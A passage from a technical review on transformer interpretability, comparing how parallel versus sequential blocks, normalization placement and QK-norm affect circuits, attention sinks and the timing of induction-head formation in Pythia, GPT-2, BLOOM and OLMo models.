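| 2 | A1→A2; A1→M2; M1→A2; M1→M2 | A1→M1; A2→M2 |
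| 3 | – | A1→M1→A2; A1→M1→M2; A1→A2→M2; M1→A2→M2 |
| 4 | – | A1→M1→A2→M2 |

A path can cross a sequential layer in four ways (skip it, use attention, use the MLP, or use attention and then the MLP), but a parallel layer allows only the first three. Two layers therefore allow 16 paths with sequential blocks and 9 with parallel ones, while twelve layers allow about 16.8 million and about 531,000. The longest path through twelve layers falls from 24 sublayers to 12.

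These counts treat each attention sublayer as a single unit, although a signal can enter a head through its query, key or value. They also include every available connection, whether or not a trained model uses it.

In a model with parallel blocks, a circuit needs at least one layer for each sublayer in its chain, where each sublayer uses the previous one's output. With sequential blocks, an attention step and the MLP step right after it can share a layer.

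| Computation | Chain | Minimum layers, sequential | Minimum layers, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | attention → attention | 2 | 2 |
| Recognizing a word made of two tokens | attention → MLP | 1 | 2 |
| Merging a name, looking up a fact, moving it to the end | attention → MLP → attention | 2 | 3 |
| Two rounds of fetching and processing | attention → MLP → attention → MLP | 2 | 4 |

Induction needs no extra depth in a parallel model, because the previous-token head and the induction head already sit in different layers. If an MLP also cleans up the previous-token signal before the induction head reads it, a sequential model still needs only two layers, but a parallel model needs three.

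Needing an extra layer matters most in small models. Pythia-70M has six layers, so two rounds of fetching information with attention and processing it with an MLP take up at least four of them. Larger Pythia models don't always have more layers. Pythia-410M has 24 and Pythia-1B has 16, so the longest possible chain of steps is shorter in the larger model.

### The first MLP sees one token

RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, so the input to Pythia's first layer is just the token embedding. The first MLP receives only this embedding, so its output for "York" is the same in "New York" and "Duke of York". A researcher could compute this output once for every token in the vocabulary and add it to the embedding table. In GPT-2, the first MLP's input also includes the position vector and the output of the first attention sublayer.

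Suppose the model needs to recognize "New York". Let u be 1 if the current token is "York", and let v be 1 if a head has found "New" just before it. A neuron that computes max(0, u + v − 1) responds only when both are 1. The first MLP of a sequential model can contain this neuron. In Pythia, u and v first reach an MLP together in the second layer. The same delay applies to longer phrases, or contextual n-grams, whose meaning depends on earlier words.

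Attention can partly make up for this. A head whose query for "York" matches the key for "New" attends strongly only when both words occur, so its output can signal the pair without any MLP. Kamoda and colleagues found this kind of matching in GPT-2's first layer, where "iens" attends to "sap". But a head's output is limited to 64 dimensions in Pythia-70M, while the MLP has 2,048 neurons for recognizing combinations. Pythia can therefore detect some pairs in its first layer, but it can't use MLP neurons to detect them until the second.

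The practical effect of this restriction is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that removing the first layer's attention from trained GPT-2 raised perplexity far more than removing any later layer's attention. This shows that early context is important to GPT-2, but not how much of that context passes through the first MLP.

### Circuits in trained Pythia models

Circuit studies support the claim that parallel blocks leave connections between attention heads intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B, on copying a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. A search over the connections between attention heads and MLPs found copying circuits in all five, even though Pythia has no link from attention to MLP within a layer.

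*Talking Heads* (2024) traces a longer chain in Pythia-160M on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. An induction head in layer 4 feeds a head in layer 6, which steers a head in layer 9 away from one of the names. (Circuit studies number layers from 0.) Each head reads from an earlier layer, so the chain would need the same depth in a sequential model.

Tasks that need an MLP after attention are a harder test. In one such task, the model has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a plausible end year. According to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), attention heads in GPT-2 small bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 process it. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the probability of years later than the start year.

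*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares how GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers, perform the same kind of task. In Pythia, it finds five relevant attention heads in layers 5, 7 and 8, and an MLP component in layers 10 and 11. In a parallel block, the MLP can't read the attention output of its own layer, only that of earlier layers. The MLPs in this circuit come at least two layers after the heads, so this restriction doesn't seem to affect it.

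*Beyond Patching* also reports that the circuit in GPT-2 relies on only two attention heads, without the broad MLP component found in Pythia. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since Pythia's parallel blocks restrict its MLPs. But the earlier GPT-2 study found that MLPs do the comparison, so the difference between the models may come partly from the method. The two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and position encoding.

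Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 copying circuits using tokens of different frequencies and found that circuits with different connections did the same computation. Even repeated searches under the same conditions selected different connections. In every model above 70M parameters, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A difference in the number of heads between GPT-2 and Pythia is therefore not enough to show that their mechanisms differ.

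Results on factual recall fit the predicted wiring but don't test whether parallel blocks need an extra layer. *Beyond Patching* finds that one attention head dominates this task in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In Pythia-6.9B, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) finds that attention has most of its effect in early layers, while MLPs contribute more to the correct fact near the end. With 32 layers, that model has plenty of room for one additional step. A better test would identify the layer that first combines the parts of a name and check whether it comes one layer later than in a matched sequential model.

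No MLP processes the output of Pythia's final attention sublayer, so that output passes only through the final norm before the output matrix. *Beyond Patching* finds that the last attention layer of Pythia-160M clearly separates families of tasks, and that GPT-2 small has no equally clean counterpart. One would expect this if the layer had to write its results in a form ready for output, but the comparison can't establish that parallel blocks are the cause.

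### Whether parallel blocks delay circuits

No published study appears to train the same model with both block types and track its circuits across checkpoints. Kim and colleagues varied the block type but compared the finished models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks circuits through training but compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B. Pythia has parallel blocks and OLMo has sequential ones, and the models also differ in head size and how much of each head RoPE rotates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training corpus, contrary to the paper's claim.

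In that comparison, the first four layers of Pythia 1B had no attention-sink heads at any checkpoint examined, while in OLMo 1B this was true of only the first two layers. Parallel blocks could explain part of this two-layer gap. If a sink depends on attention identifying the first token, an MLP marking it and a later head using the mark, parallel blocks would move the earliest possible sink one layer later. But nobody has tested whether sinks form this way in these models, and the corpus or another design difference could explain the whole gap.

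The basic induction circuit needs two layers in either design, so path counting gives no reason to expect induction heads to form later in Pythia. A delay could still arise indirectly, for example if sequential models use their first MLP to strengthen the previous-token signal. Circuits in which an MLP processes context fetched by attention are more likely to form late in Pythia, because attention in one layer and an MLP in a later layer have to learn to work together. But the second layer's MLP can also read the first layer's attention output in a sequential model, so both designs can learn that route from the first training step.

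Any delay should be easiest to see in Pythia-70M, where one layer is a sixth of the network, and in tasks whose computation alternates repeatedly between attention and MLPs. These timing predictions are untested. A circuit's minimum depth determines where it can form, but not how many training steps the model needs to learn it.

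## Where normalization sits and what it does to attention

Pythia and GPT-2 arrange their layers differently, but both normalize the residual stream before it enters a sublayer. OLMo 2 instead feeds the unnormalized stream into each sublayer and normalizes the sublayer's output. The placement affects how large a head's query and key vectors become, and how much of an early head's output a later head can still use.

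### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Take a stream vector x with D entries, mean μ and variance σ². LayerNorm centres the entries on zero, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a trained gain g and bias b:

LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b_i

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. GPT-2, Pythia and BLOOM use this version. OLMo 1 drops the gain and bias:

LayerNorm without parameters(x)_i = (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

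Groeneveld and colleagues believed this was the safest option, and it was also the fastest they considered. OLMo 2 uses RMSNorm, which has a gain but no bias and doesn't subtract the mean:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / √((1/D) Σ x_j² + ε)

With gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns (4, 2, 0, 2) into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), and RMSNorm turns it into (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of entries. In a model 4,096 entries wide, the normalized vector always has length 64.

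The choice of normalization formula seems to matter little. Walsh and colleagues found no difference between RMSNorm and LayerNorm without parameters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the next linear layer in a pre-norm model can absorb the gain.

### Three placements in a layer

With N for either kind of normalization, the three placements give these sequential layers:

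| Placement | Attention step | MLP step | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h = x + Attention(N(x)) | y = h + MLP(N(h)) | GPT-2, BLOOM, OLMo 1 |
| Post-norm | h = N(x + Attention(x)) | y = N(h + MLP(h)) | the original transformer |
| Output norm | h = x + N(Attention(x)) | y = h + N(MLP(h)) | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 |

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists both Pythia and GPT-2 as pre-norm, but the table omits Pythia because its blocks are parallel. Le Scao and colleagues based BLOOM on the GPT-2 architecture. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues print the old and new layer equations side by side. In those equations the MLP takes h as input, which confirms that the x in their other formula is a misprint.

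In a pre-norm model, heads in every layer receive vectors of standard length. With output norm, heads read the residual stream without normalizing it first. If the residual stream vector is four times as long in a late layer as in an early one, the same weights produce queries and keys four times as long, and attention logits sixteen times as large. QK-norm removes this factor. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models with output norm but without QK-norm, and training consistently diverged before 140 billion tokens.

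Output norm also makes the heads in a layer share a fixed total length, because it applies to their combined output. Suppose 32 heads write equally long, unrelated vectors. Each vector is then about 18% as long as the combined output. If one head doubles its output, its figure rises to 34% and the others fall slightly. If most heads attend mainly to the first token and write almost nothing, the norm scales up whatever the remaining heads write, whereas a pre-norm layer can write less in total.

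### How an early head's signal fades

In a pre-norm model, the residual stream at any depth is the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers, and nothing limits the size of these outputs. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that pre-norm streams can grow without bound. It also proves that if a model normalizes both the inputs and outputs of its sublayers, the average size of the stream's entries grows at most linearly with depth. This limit comes from normalizing the outputs, so the same reasoning applies to OLMo 2.

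As the stream grows, each earlier contribution becomes a smaller part of it. Suppose the token embedding and every sublayer output have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In layer 2, a previous-token head writes a signal of length 0.5 as part of the attention output. An induction head in layer 3 reads the stream after four sublayers, when the stream's length is √(1 + 4) = 2.24 and the signal's length is 22% of that. At the input to layer 6, ten sublayers have written to the stream, its length is √11 = 3.32, and the signal's length is 15% of that.

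| Layer of the induction head | Signal, pre-norm or output norm | Signal, post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 25% |
| 6 | 15% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 10% | 0.05% |

Under post-norm, the signal fades much faster. Each sublayer adds a vector as long as the stream, and the normalization then divides the sum by √2. A post-norm model can slow the fading by learning shorter updates.

In the pre-norm case, fading affects the induction head's attention logit twice. The key contains the faded signal from the previous-token head, and the query contains the current token's embedding, which has faded by the same factor. With the same weights, the logit is inversely proportional to the squared length of the stream. A match that adds 10 nats to the logit in layer 3 adds only 4.5 nats in layer 6. If 999 other tokens have a logit of zero, attention to the target falls from 96% to 9%.

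The head can compensate if its query and key weights are each about 1.5 times as large. QK-norm cancels the effect of larger weights, but it also makes a weakened signal matter less. If a head's key matrix picks up only the previous-token signal and ignores the rest of the stream, normalizing that head's keys restores the signal to full length.

### The gradient early in training

The gradient passing back through a normalization is inversely proportional to the length of the vector it normalizes. Walsh and colleagues explain that short embeddings therefore lead to large gradients in early layers, where the stream is mostly the token embedding. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, was making OLMo's embeddings too short. When they excluded the embeddings from weight decay, the gradient's spike score, which is the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations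 from the recent average, fell from 0.16 to 0.092.

The same rule affects composition. The gradient that trains the previous-token head to produce output an induction head can use passes back through the normalization at the induction head's input. In the example, this gradient is about a third smaller if the induction head is in layer 6 than if it is in layer 3. This favours pairs of heads in nearby layers, although other factors could outweigh it in a trained model. Under post-norm, the direct path from layer 12 back to layer 2 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 1,000.

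Output norm creates a different problem at the start of training. OLMo 2's weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a token embedding in the 7B model has a length of about 1.3. If the gains start at 1, as is usual, the first attention sublayer adds a vector of length 64, and the current token's embedding is only about 2% as long as that. In a pre-norm model, attention that averages many unrelated tokens produces a short vector, which is added without being lengthened first.

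An induction head needs the current token's identity for its query, so this could slow matching until training lengthens the embeddings or lowers the gains. Walsh and colleagues do not report how quickly either happens.

### QK-norm as a limit on attention logits

In OLMo 2, QK-norm is an RMSNorm. If it normalizes each head separately with gains of 1, every query and key in a head with d dimensions has length √d. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

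|s(i, j)| ≤ √d · √d / √d = √d

RoPE does not change this limit, because rotation preserves length. The largest possible logit is 8 for a 64-dimensional head and 11.3 for a 128-dimensional one, the size OLMo 2 uses. If one target has logit B and the other n − 1 tokens have logit zero, the target's attention is

a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−B))

The table shows this for four context lengths. In a perfect match, the query and key point in the same direction. In a half match, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5.

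| Head | Logit | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 dimensions, perfect match | 8.0 | 59% | 42% | 27% | 4% |
| 128 dimensions, perfect match | 11.3 | 98% | 95% | 91% | 56% |
| 128 dimensions, half match | 5.7 | 12% | 7% | 3% | 0.4% |

Training can raise QK-norm's limit on how sharp attention gets by increasing the learned gains. If the gains on queries and keys are both 1.41, all logits double, and a half match produces attention as sharp as a perfect match did before. Attention also gets sharper if the other keys point away from the query. If they point in exactly the opposite direction, the logit gap between the target and the other tokens doubles, and the target gets nearly all the attention even at 65,536 tokens.

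OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 use a looser version. According to Bertsch and colleagues, these models normalize the queries of all heads in a layer together, before splitting them, and do the same with the keys. In OLMo 2 7B, the full query has 4,096 entries and a normalized length of 64. If all 32 heads have queries and keys of equal length, each head's limit is again 11.3. But if one head's query and key are both twice that equal-share length, its limit is 45. In the extreme case, where every other head's query and key are zero, the limit would be 362.

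*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses the Olmo 3 7B configuration, including its layer-wide QK-norm. Its attention logits kept growing during training, and a few heads came to dominate. Normalizing each head separately suppressed this growth. The baseline in these tests used the Muon optimizer, while OLMo 2 used AdamW, so the problem may be less severe in the released OLMo models.

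Layer-wide normalization also restores a weakened signal less reliably. It can lengthen all of a layer's keys together, but a head whose keys are shorter than those of other heads keeps that disadvantage.

### What QK-norm removes from a head

The length of a query normally controls how sharply a token attends, and the length of a key controls how strongly a token attracts attention. QK-norm removes most of this information, because the trained gain is the same for every token. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this information. In 190-million-parameter models, they kept the direction of every key but swapped key lengths between sequences at the same position. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK-norm.

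Standard models therefore rely on the length of key vectors to predict text. An induction head, for example, could use short query vectors when the current token is unlikely to repeat a useful pattern, and long ones when a repeat is informative. With QK-norm, it would have to express this difference through the vectors' direction. The head could still perform induction, but it may have to learn a different way to do it.

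### BLOOM's extra normalization

BigScience added the embedding LayerNorm after some training runs of a preliminary model with 104 billion parameters diverged beyond recovery. It had trained that model in float16, a 16-bit number format that overflows above about 65,500. The extra norm made training much more stable.

Le Scao and colleagues measured the effect of the extra norm in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Average accuracy on the 27 tasks used to compare position encodings fell from 43.46% without the norm to 42.24% with it. The model without the norm had already reached 42.79% after 112 billion tokens, so the drop was larger than the gain from the remaining 188 billion tokens. However, they ran each design only once.

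BigScience kept the norm for the 176B model but trained it in bfloat16, which has nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers. It later acknowledged that bfloat16 might have made the norm unnecessary. It trained the smaller BLOOM models, including the 1.1B, in float16. They may not have needed the norm either, because they are far smaller than the models that had the problem.

For attention heads, the extra norm mainly changes the length of the token embedding in the stream. The first attention sublayer normalizes its input anyway, so the normalized input changes little apart from the effect of the trained gain and bias. But if the embeddings start with entries of about 0.02, the extra norm makes them about 50 times longer. By the rule for gradients, this would reduce the gradients passing back through the first layers' norms, which may be why the extra norm helped. It also makes a previous-token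 head's first outputs a smaller share of the stream. Le Scao and colleagues tested only task accuracy, so their comparison does not show whether the extra norm delays induction.

### Attention sinks in trained models

Sun and colleagues studied attention sinks and massive activations by training Llama-style 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changing one setting at a time. Massive activations are extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream, usually at the first token.

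In pre-norm models, normalization connects huge activations to attention sinks. An early MLP writes huge values at the first token, and these stay in the residual stream for most of the remaining layers. Normalization then shrinks the vector's other components, so almost any first token produces nearly the same key. A head can form a sink by producing queries that align with this key. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary entries triggered these huge values when they came first.

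The sandwich design in the table normalizes both a sublayer's input and its output. On the input side, its QK version normalizes only the queries and keys, which makes the design similar to OLMo 2's. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
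|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The design close to OLMo 2 almost eliminated massive activations but lowered the sink ratio by only four points, so sinks can evidently form without such activations. Other settings changed the sink ratio much more. Changing the peak learning rate of the pre-norm model moved it between 18.6% and 51.5%, and training for another 100 billion tokens raised it from 46.0% to 63.3%. Reducing the head size from 128 dimensions to 32 lowered it to 27.9%. A difference in sinks between two model families could therefore have many causes besides normalization.

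Bertsch and colleagues found a clearer effect of QK-norm on sinks. They trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer, learning-rate schedule and data order. Each model had 140 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training, then 10 billion tokens of long texts. On 100 long documents, models with QK-norm put less attention on the first 100 visible tokens. The effect looks larger than in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, possibly in part because this measure of a sink covers more than the first token and the documents are much longer than most training texts.

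### Attention to relevant earlier text

The same 26 models show that normalization can affect how well a model finds information. On HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, replacing QK-norm and output norm with pre-norm in the Olmo 3 design raised the score by 6 points at 32,000 tokens. Adding QK-norm and output norm to the Llama 3 design lowered its score by 3.8 points. Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the effect to QK-norm and a smaller part to the order of normalization.

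They also hid a sentence in long documents and measured attention to it after the model had read the whole prompt. Every model with QK-norm gave the sentence less attention than the models without it did. While the models generated their answers, though, heads differed little in how much they attended to the sentence. The models may have been too weak for this test, since these scores were very low throughout.

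Tao and colleagues reached a similar result with separately trained 7-billion-parameter models. They measured how strongly attention favoured relevant sentences over distracting text. With one relevant sentence, the score was 0.272 for standard attention and 0.238 for QK-norm. With three, the scores were almost equal, at 0.418 and 0.415. Tao and colleagues were promoting an alternative to QK-norm, but their result is more credible because it agrees with that of Bertsch and colleagues.

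It is less clear whether QK-norm makes attention more or less spread out overall. Bertsch and colleagues report that it lowers entropy, a measure of spread, but an earlier study they cite found the opposite. Neither result shows the effect on induction heads, because both are averages over all heads, including sinks and local heads.

Training loss explained only 29% of the variation in HELMET scores across the 26 models, so two models with similar loss curves can attend quite differently to distant text.

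### Stability and learning speed

The evidence that normalization improves stability is stronger than the evidence that it changes circuits. Walsh and colleagues found that output norm and QK-norm together reduced the gradient's spike score from 0.108 to 0.069, but neither worked well alone. *Peri-LN* (2025) compared the OLMo 2 arrangement with one that normalizes every sublayer's input and output, and found similar loss and stability. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. In that model, QK-norm prevented a large gradient spike and slightly improved the loss, but reduced training throughput by almost 10%.

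Better stability can speed up learning by allowing a higher learning rate. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) retrained a 360-million-parameter model with and without QK-norm at three learning rates. QK-norm gave no consistent gain at the two lower rates, but it prevented loss spikes at higher ones. In OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues found that higher learning rates lowered the loss faster at first, as long as training stayed stable. The lower of two rates reached a lower loss than the other only after more than 200 billion tokens, long after induction heads usually form. If QK-norm allows a higher rate, circuits might form earlier because of the rate rather than anything QK-norm does inside a head.

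QK-norm could also directly affect how fast attention patterns form. With starting weights like OLMo 2's, the attention logits in a pre-norm model initially have a standard deviation of about 0.2 at width 512 and about 1.6 at width 4,096. Applying QK-norm to each head separately, with gains of 1, sets it to about 1 at any width. A small change to a query weight then moves the logits about five times as far in the narrow model as it would without QK-norm, so attention patterns could form faster there, but it moves them less in the wide model.

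The matched runs by Tao and colleagues fit this pattern, although they measured loss rather than circuits. QK-norm lowered the validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 at 190 million parameters and from 3.54 to 3.52 at 370 million. It made no difference at 760 million and 1 billion, and at 7 billion the loss was 0.01 higher with QK-norm. Each design was run only once, so the smallest differences are weak evidence.

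Comparing OLMo-0424 with OLMo 2 would not settle the question, because Walsh and colleagues also changed other things that affect early training. The new initialization converged slightly more slowly, and a smaller epsilon in AdamW allowed larger early updates and made the loss fall faster. The 26 models from Bertsch and colleagues are a better starting point because they share a data order and learning-rate schedule, and each has 38 checkpoints. If the first checkpoints are early enough, they could be used to find when induction heads form.

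If QK-norm keeps attention to the target lower, though, the same circuit would appear to form later under a fixed threshold. To help distinguish a circuit that forms late from one whose attention is less sharply focused, researchers could measure when the prefix-matching score reaches half its final value and when the model starts to predict repeated tokens better.

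## When induction heads appear in released checkpoints

The predictions about timing so far come from how attention layers work, and only a few studies have tested such ideas by measuring heads throughout training. The best-known of these, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), compared how well each of 34 transformers at Anthropic predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. The gap shows how much a model gains from earlier text. In models with more than one layer, it grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump.

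Later studies give different ranges for when induction heads form. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) cite the Anthropic work for 1 to 3 billion tokens and an earlier study by two of them for 64 million to 2 billion. The 2026 paper's experiments explain much of the difference.

### One small model, many training settings

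Aoyama and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 50 million parameters, two layers and eight heads per layer on one billion tokens of English web text. They varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch of 16 sequences, then varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences with a context of 1,024 tokens. They also trained GPT-2 models with 125 and 350 million parameters in seven settings each, and added six released Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

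The score at each checkpoint is the highest prefix-matching score of any head, measured on 50-token blocks, or on shorter blocks for models with very short contexts. Three connected straight lines, fitted to the score curve, cover the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. The emergence point is where the first line meets the second. This rule dates the start of the rise without a threshold, and it works even if the highest-scoring head changes during training. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

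They trained the 50-million-parameter model with three random seeds in six of the settings. The table converts their average emergence points into steps and tokens. The last column gives the step predicted by their fitted formula, which is explained below.

| Batch × context | Measured step | Measured tokens | Step from formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 15,600 |
| 16 × 256 | 6,730 | 28 million | 6,610 |
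| 16 × 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,800 |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million | 1,820 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,300 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 813 | 426 million | 776 |

Changing only batch size and context length moved the start of induction by a factor of 20 in tokens and 25 in steps. The runs that started induction earlier in tokens started it later in steps. A difference of a few billion tokens between two model families is therefore weak evidence about the effect of architecture unless they were trained with similar settings.

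Formation times varied little across seeds, with standard deviations between about 2% and 16%. They are less precise than this suggests, because the checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart between 10 and 100 million tokens, and 100 million apart after that. The figure of 21 million tokens, for example, depends mostly on checkpoints at 10, 20 and 30 million.

### The batch-and-context law

Aoyama and colleagues fitted one formula to 35 models, leaving out those that formed no induction heads. With B for the batch size in sequences, C for the context length in tokens and N for the number of training tokens at the emergence point:

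N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, where ln T = 13.26

T is then about 574,000. Dividing by B × C, the number of tokens per step, gives the emergence point in steps:

steps = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch reduces the steps by 23%, but each step uses twice as many tokens, so the token count rises by 55%. Doubling the context reduces the steps by 35% and raises the token count by 30%. The proposed explanation is that an update based on more text is more useful, but not in proportion to the amount of text.

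Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads appeared, but the 95% confidence interval is wide: the largest model could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many steps as the smallest. The models ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of 138, which is just over two orders of magnitude rather than the "more than three" the paper reports. Within Pythia, larger models also had lower peak learning rates, from 0.001 at 70 million parameters to 0.00012 at 6.9 billion, according to Biderman and colleagues, so the effects of size and learning rate could be cancelling each other out.

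The formula also doesn't capture how the effect of batch size levels off. Raising the batch from 16 to 128 sequences reduced the steps by 70%, but raising it from 128 to 512 reduced them by only 16%, where the formula predicts 54% and 40%. Aoyama and colleagues also note that the emergence point changes little for batches above 128. The formula can overestimate the effect of context length too. At a batch of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context reduced the steps by 11% instead of the predicted 35%. In some runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction may even have started later, perhaps because the target is harder to find among more tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues don't treat this reversal as established. The formula is therefore least certain for large batches and long contexts, the settings most released models use.

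### Predictions for the released models

For Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences and context of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives

ln N = 13.26 + 0.63 × ln 1,024 + 0.38 × ln 2,048 = 20.52

so N is about 0.82 billion tokens, or step 390. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, which would fall on either side of the start. The table applies the same calculation to the other families, using their published settings.

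| Model | Batch × context | Predicted tokens | Predicted step | First public checkpoint after step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 replications | 512 × 1,024 | 0.41 billion | 780 | step 10 |
| Pythia | 1,024 × 2,048 | 0.82 billion | 390 | step 1 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 256 × 2,048 | 0.34 billion | 650 | step 1,000 (0.52 billion) |
| BLOOM 176B | 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.27 billion | 300 | step 5,000 (at most 21 billion) |
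| OLMo 1 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.27 billion | 300 | step 1,000 (4.2 billion) |
| OLMo 1B, 0724 revision | 512 × 4,096 | 0.69 billion | 330 | step 1,000 (2.1 billion) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.07 billion | 250 | 1 billion or earlier |

The batch size for the 0724 revision is inferred from its 2.1 million tokens per step and its context of 4,096. The information about OLMo 1's first checkpoint comes from Aoyama and colleagues, who left OLMo out of their study because its checkpoints start too late.

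If the formula is roughly right, induction starts before the first public checkpoint in both BLOOM models, in OLMo 1 and in the 0724 revision of OLMo 1B. OLMo 2 7B is borderline, since its first checkpoint could fall just before induction starts.

The small BLOOM model could be useful for comparing short and long repeats under ALiBi, because its checkpoint at step 1,000 might fall while the circuit is forming. Its batch is a quarter the size of Pythia's, and the formula predicts that formation starts at step 650, before the long gap in the model's checkpoints.

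These predictions assume that the formula applies to models unlike the 35 it was derived from. None of those used ALiBi, output norm or QK-norm, and none had a batch above 1,024 sequences. OLMo 1 7B also warmed up much more slowly than the GPT-2 runs, which reached their peak learning rate after 1% of training, or 10 million tokens, before induction began. After 1.27 billion tokens, OLMo 1 7B's learning rate would be only about 6% of its peak, so induction could well start later than the table's estimate.

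### GPT-2 and Pythia on one line

One formula predicts how many training tokens it takes for induction heads to form in both GPT-2 and Pythia, despite their different position encodings and block types. Its predictions correlate with the measured token counts at 0.986. The Pythia models are not clear outliers, as they would be if their design delayed induction tenfold compared with GPT-2's. This suggests that these design choices matter less than batch size and context length.

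The correlation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A token count is the number of steps multiplied by B × C, so the predicted and measured token counts share a factor that varies about 4,000-fold across the models. Even a formula that predicted the same number of steps for every model would produce a high correlation. Predicting steps for models left out of the fit is a harder test, in which the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

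The match isn't a test of architecture either, because the line was fitted partly to the Pythia models. All six have the same batch size and context length, and no GPT-2 model in the study has that combination. If Pythia's design made induction start somewhat later, the delay could appear in the fit as an effect of its large batch size. Pythia also differs from the GPT-2 runs in corpus, tokenizer and learning rate.

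Aoyama and colleagues fit the formula to only the six repeated GPT-2 settings. The average of those fits predicts that a model with Pythia's batch size and context length would start forming induction heads at about step 330. But the number of steps levels off at large batches and long contexts, and extrapolating from the last measured changes instead gives about step 660. The top induction head in Pythia 1B starts to rise between steps 256 and 512. Pythia could therefore need less than half as many steps as GPT-2 under the same settings, or about 50% more. These data rule out a very large effect of architecture, but architecture could still change the starting step by a factor of two.

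A better comparison would hold batch size and context length fixed, as Michaelov and colleagues do with their near-matched GPT-2 and Pythia models. By the formula, induction heads should form in both at about step 780, well within their 4,000 training steps. Architecture may affect the timing, since Olsson and colleagues moved the abrupt change to a different point in training by altering how attention works.

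### How repetitive text affects the rise

Induction is useful only if phrases recur, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied the amount of repetition in their training text. They cut web text into 64-token chunks and changed the share of chunks that contained a repeated token pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. Repetition may still affect the start, since the comparison covers only seven settings and the correlation between the two was −0.64.

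Another experiment used text generated from natural word-pair statistics, with two properties controlled. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, reliability affected the final score more than twice as strongly as frequency. When only 10% of repeats were reliable, no induction heads formed at any frequency.

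This boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web corpus used for the main runs, average reliability is only about 7%, but models trained on them still formed induction heads. Repeats in real text may be concentrated in certain passages, whereas in the generated text they are spread evenly.

The corpora behind the released models differ considerably on both measures. With the GPT-2 tokenizer and 2,048-token sequences, Aoyama and colleagues found the following averages:

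| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 72% | 56% |
| Dolma (OLMo 1) | 61% | 32% |
| CC-100 (the GPT-2 runs) | 53% | 17% |

By this measure, Pythia had more opportunities than OLMo 1 to learn from repeated phrases. Its scores might therefore rise faster and cross a fixed threshold first, even if induction began at the same time in both models. This is an inference, since nobody trained the same model on both the Pile and Dolma to check it.

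### Three models with about one billion active parameters

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (June 2026), Yongzhong Xu tracks induction heads and attention sinks in Pythia 1B, the 0724 revision of OLMo 1B, and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

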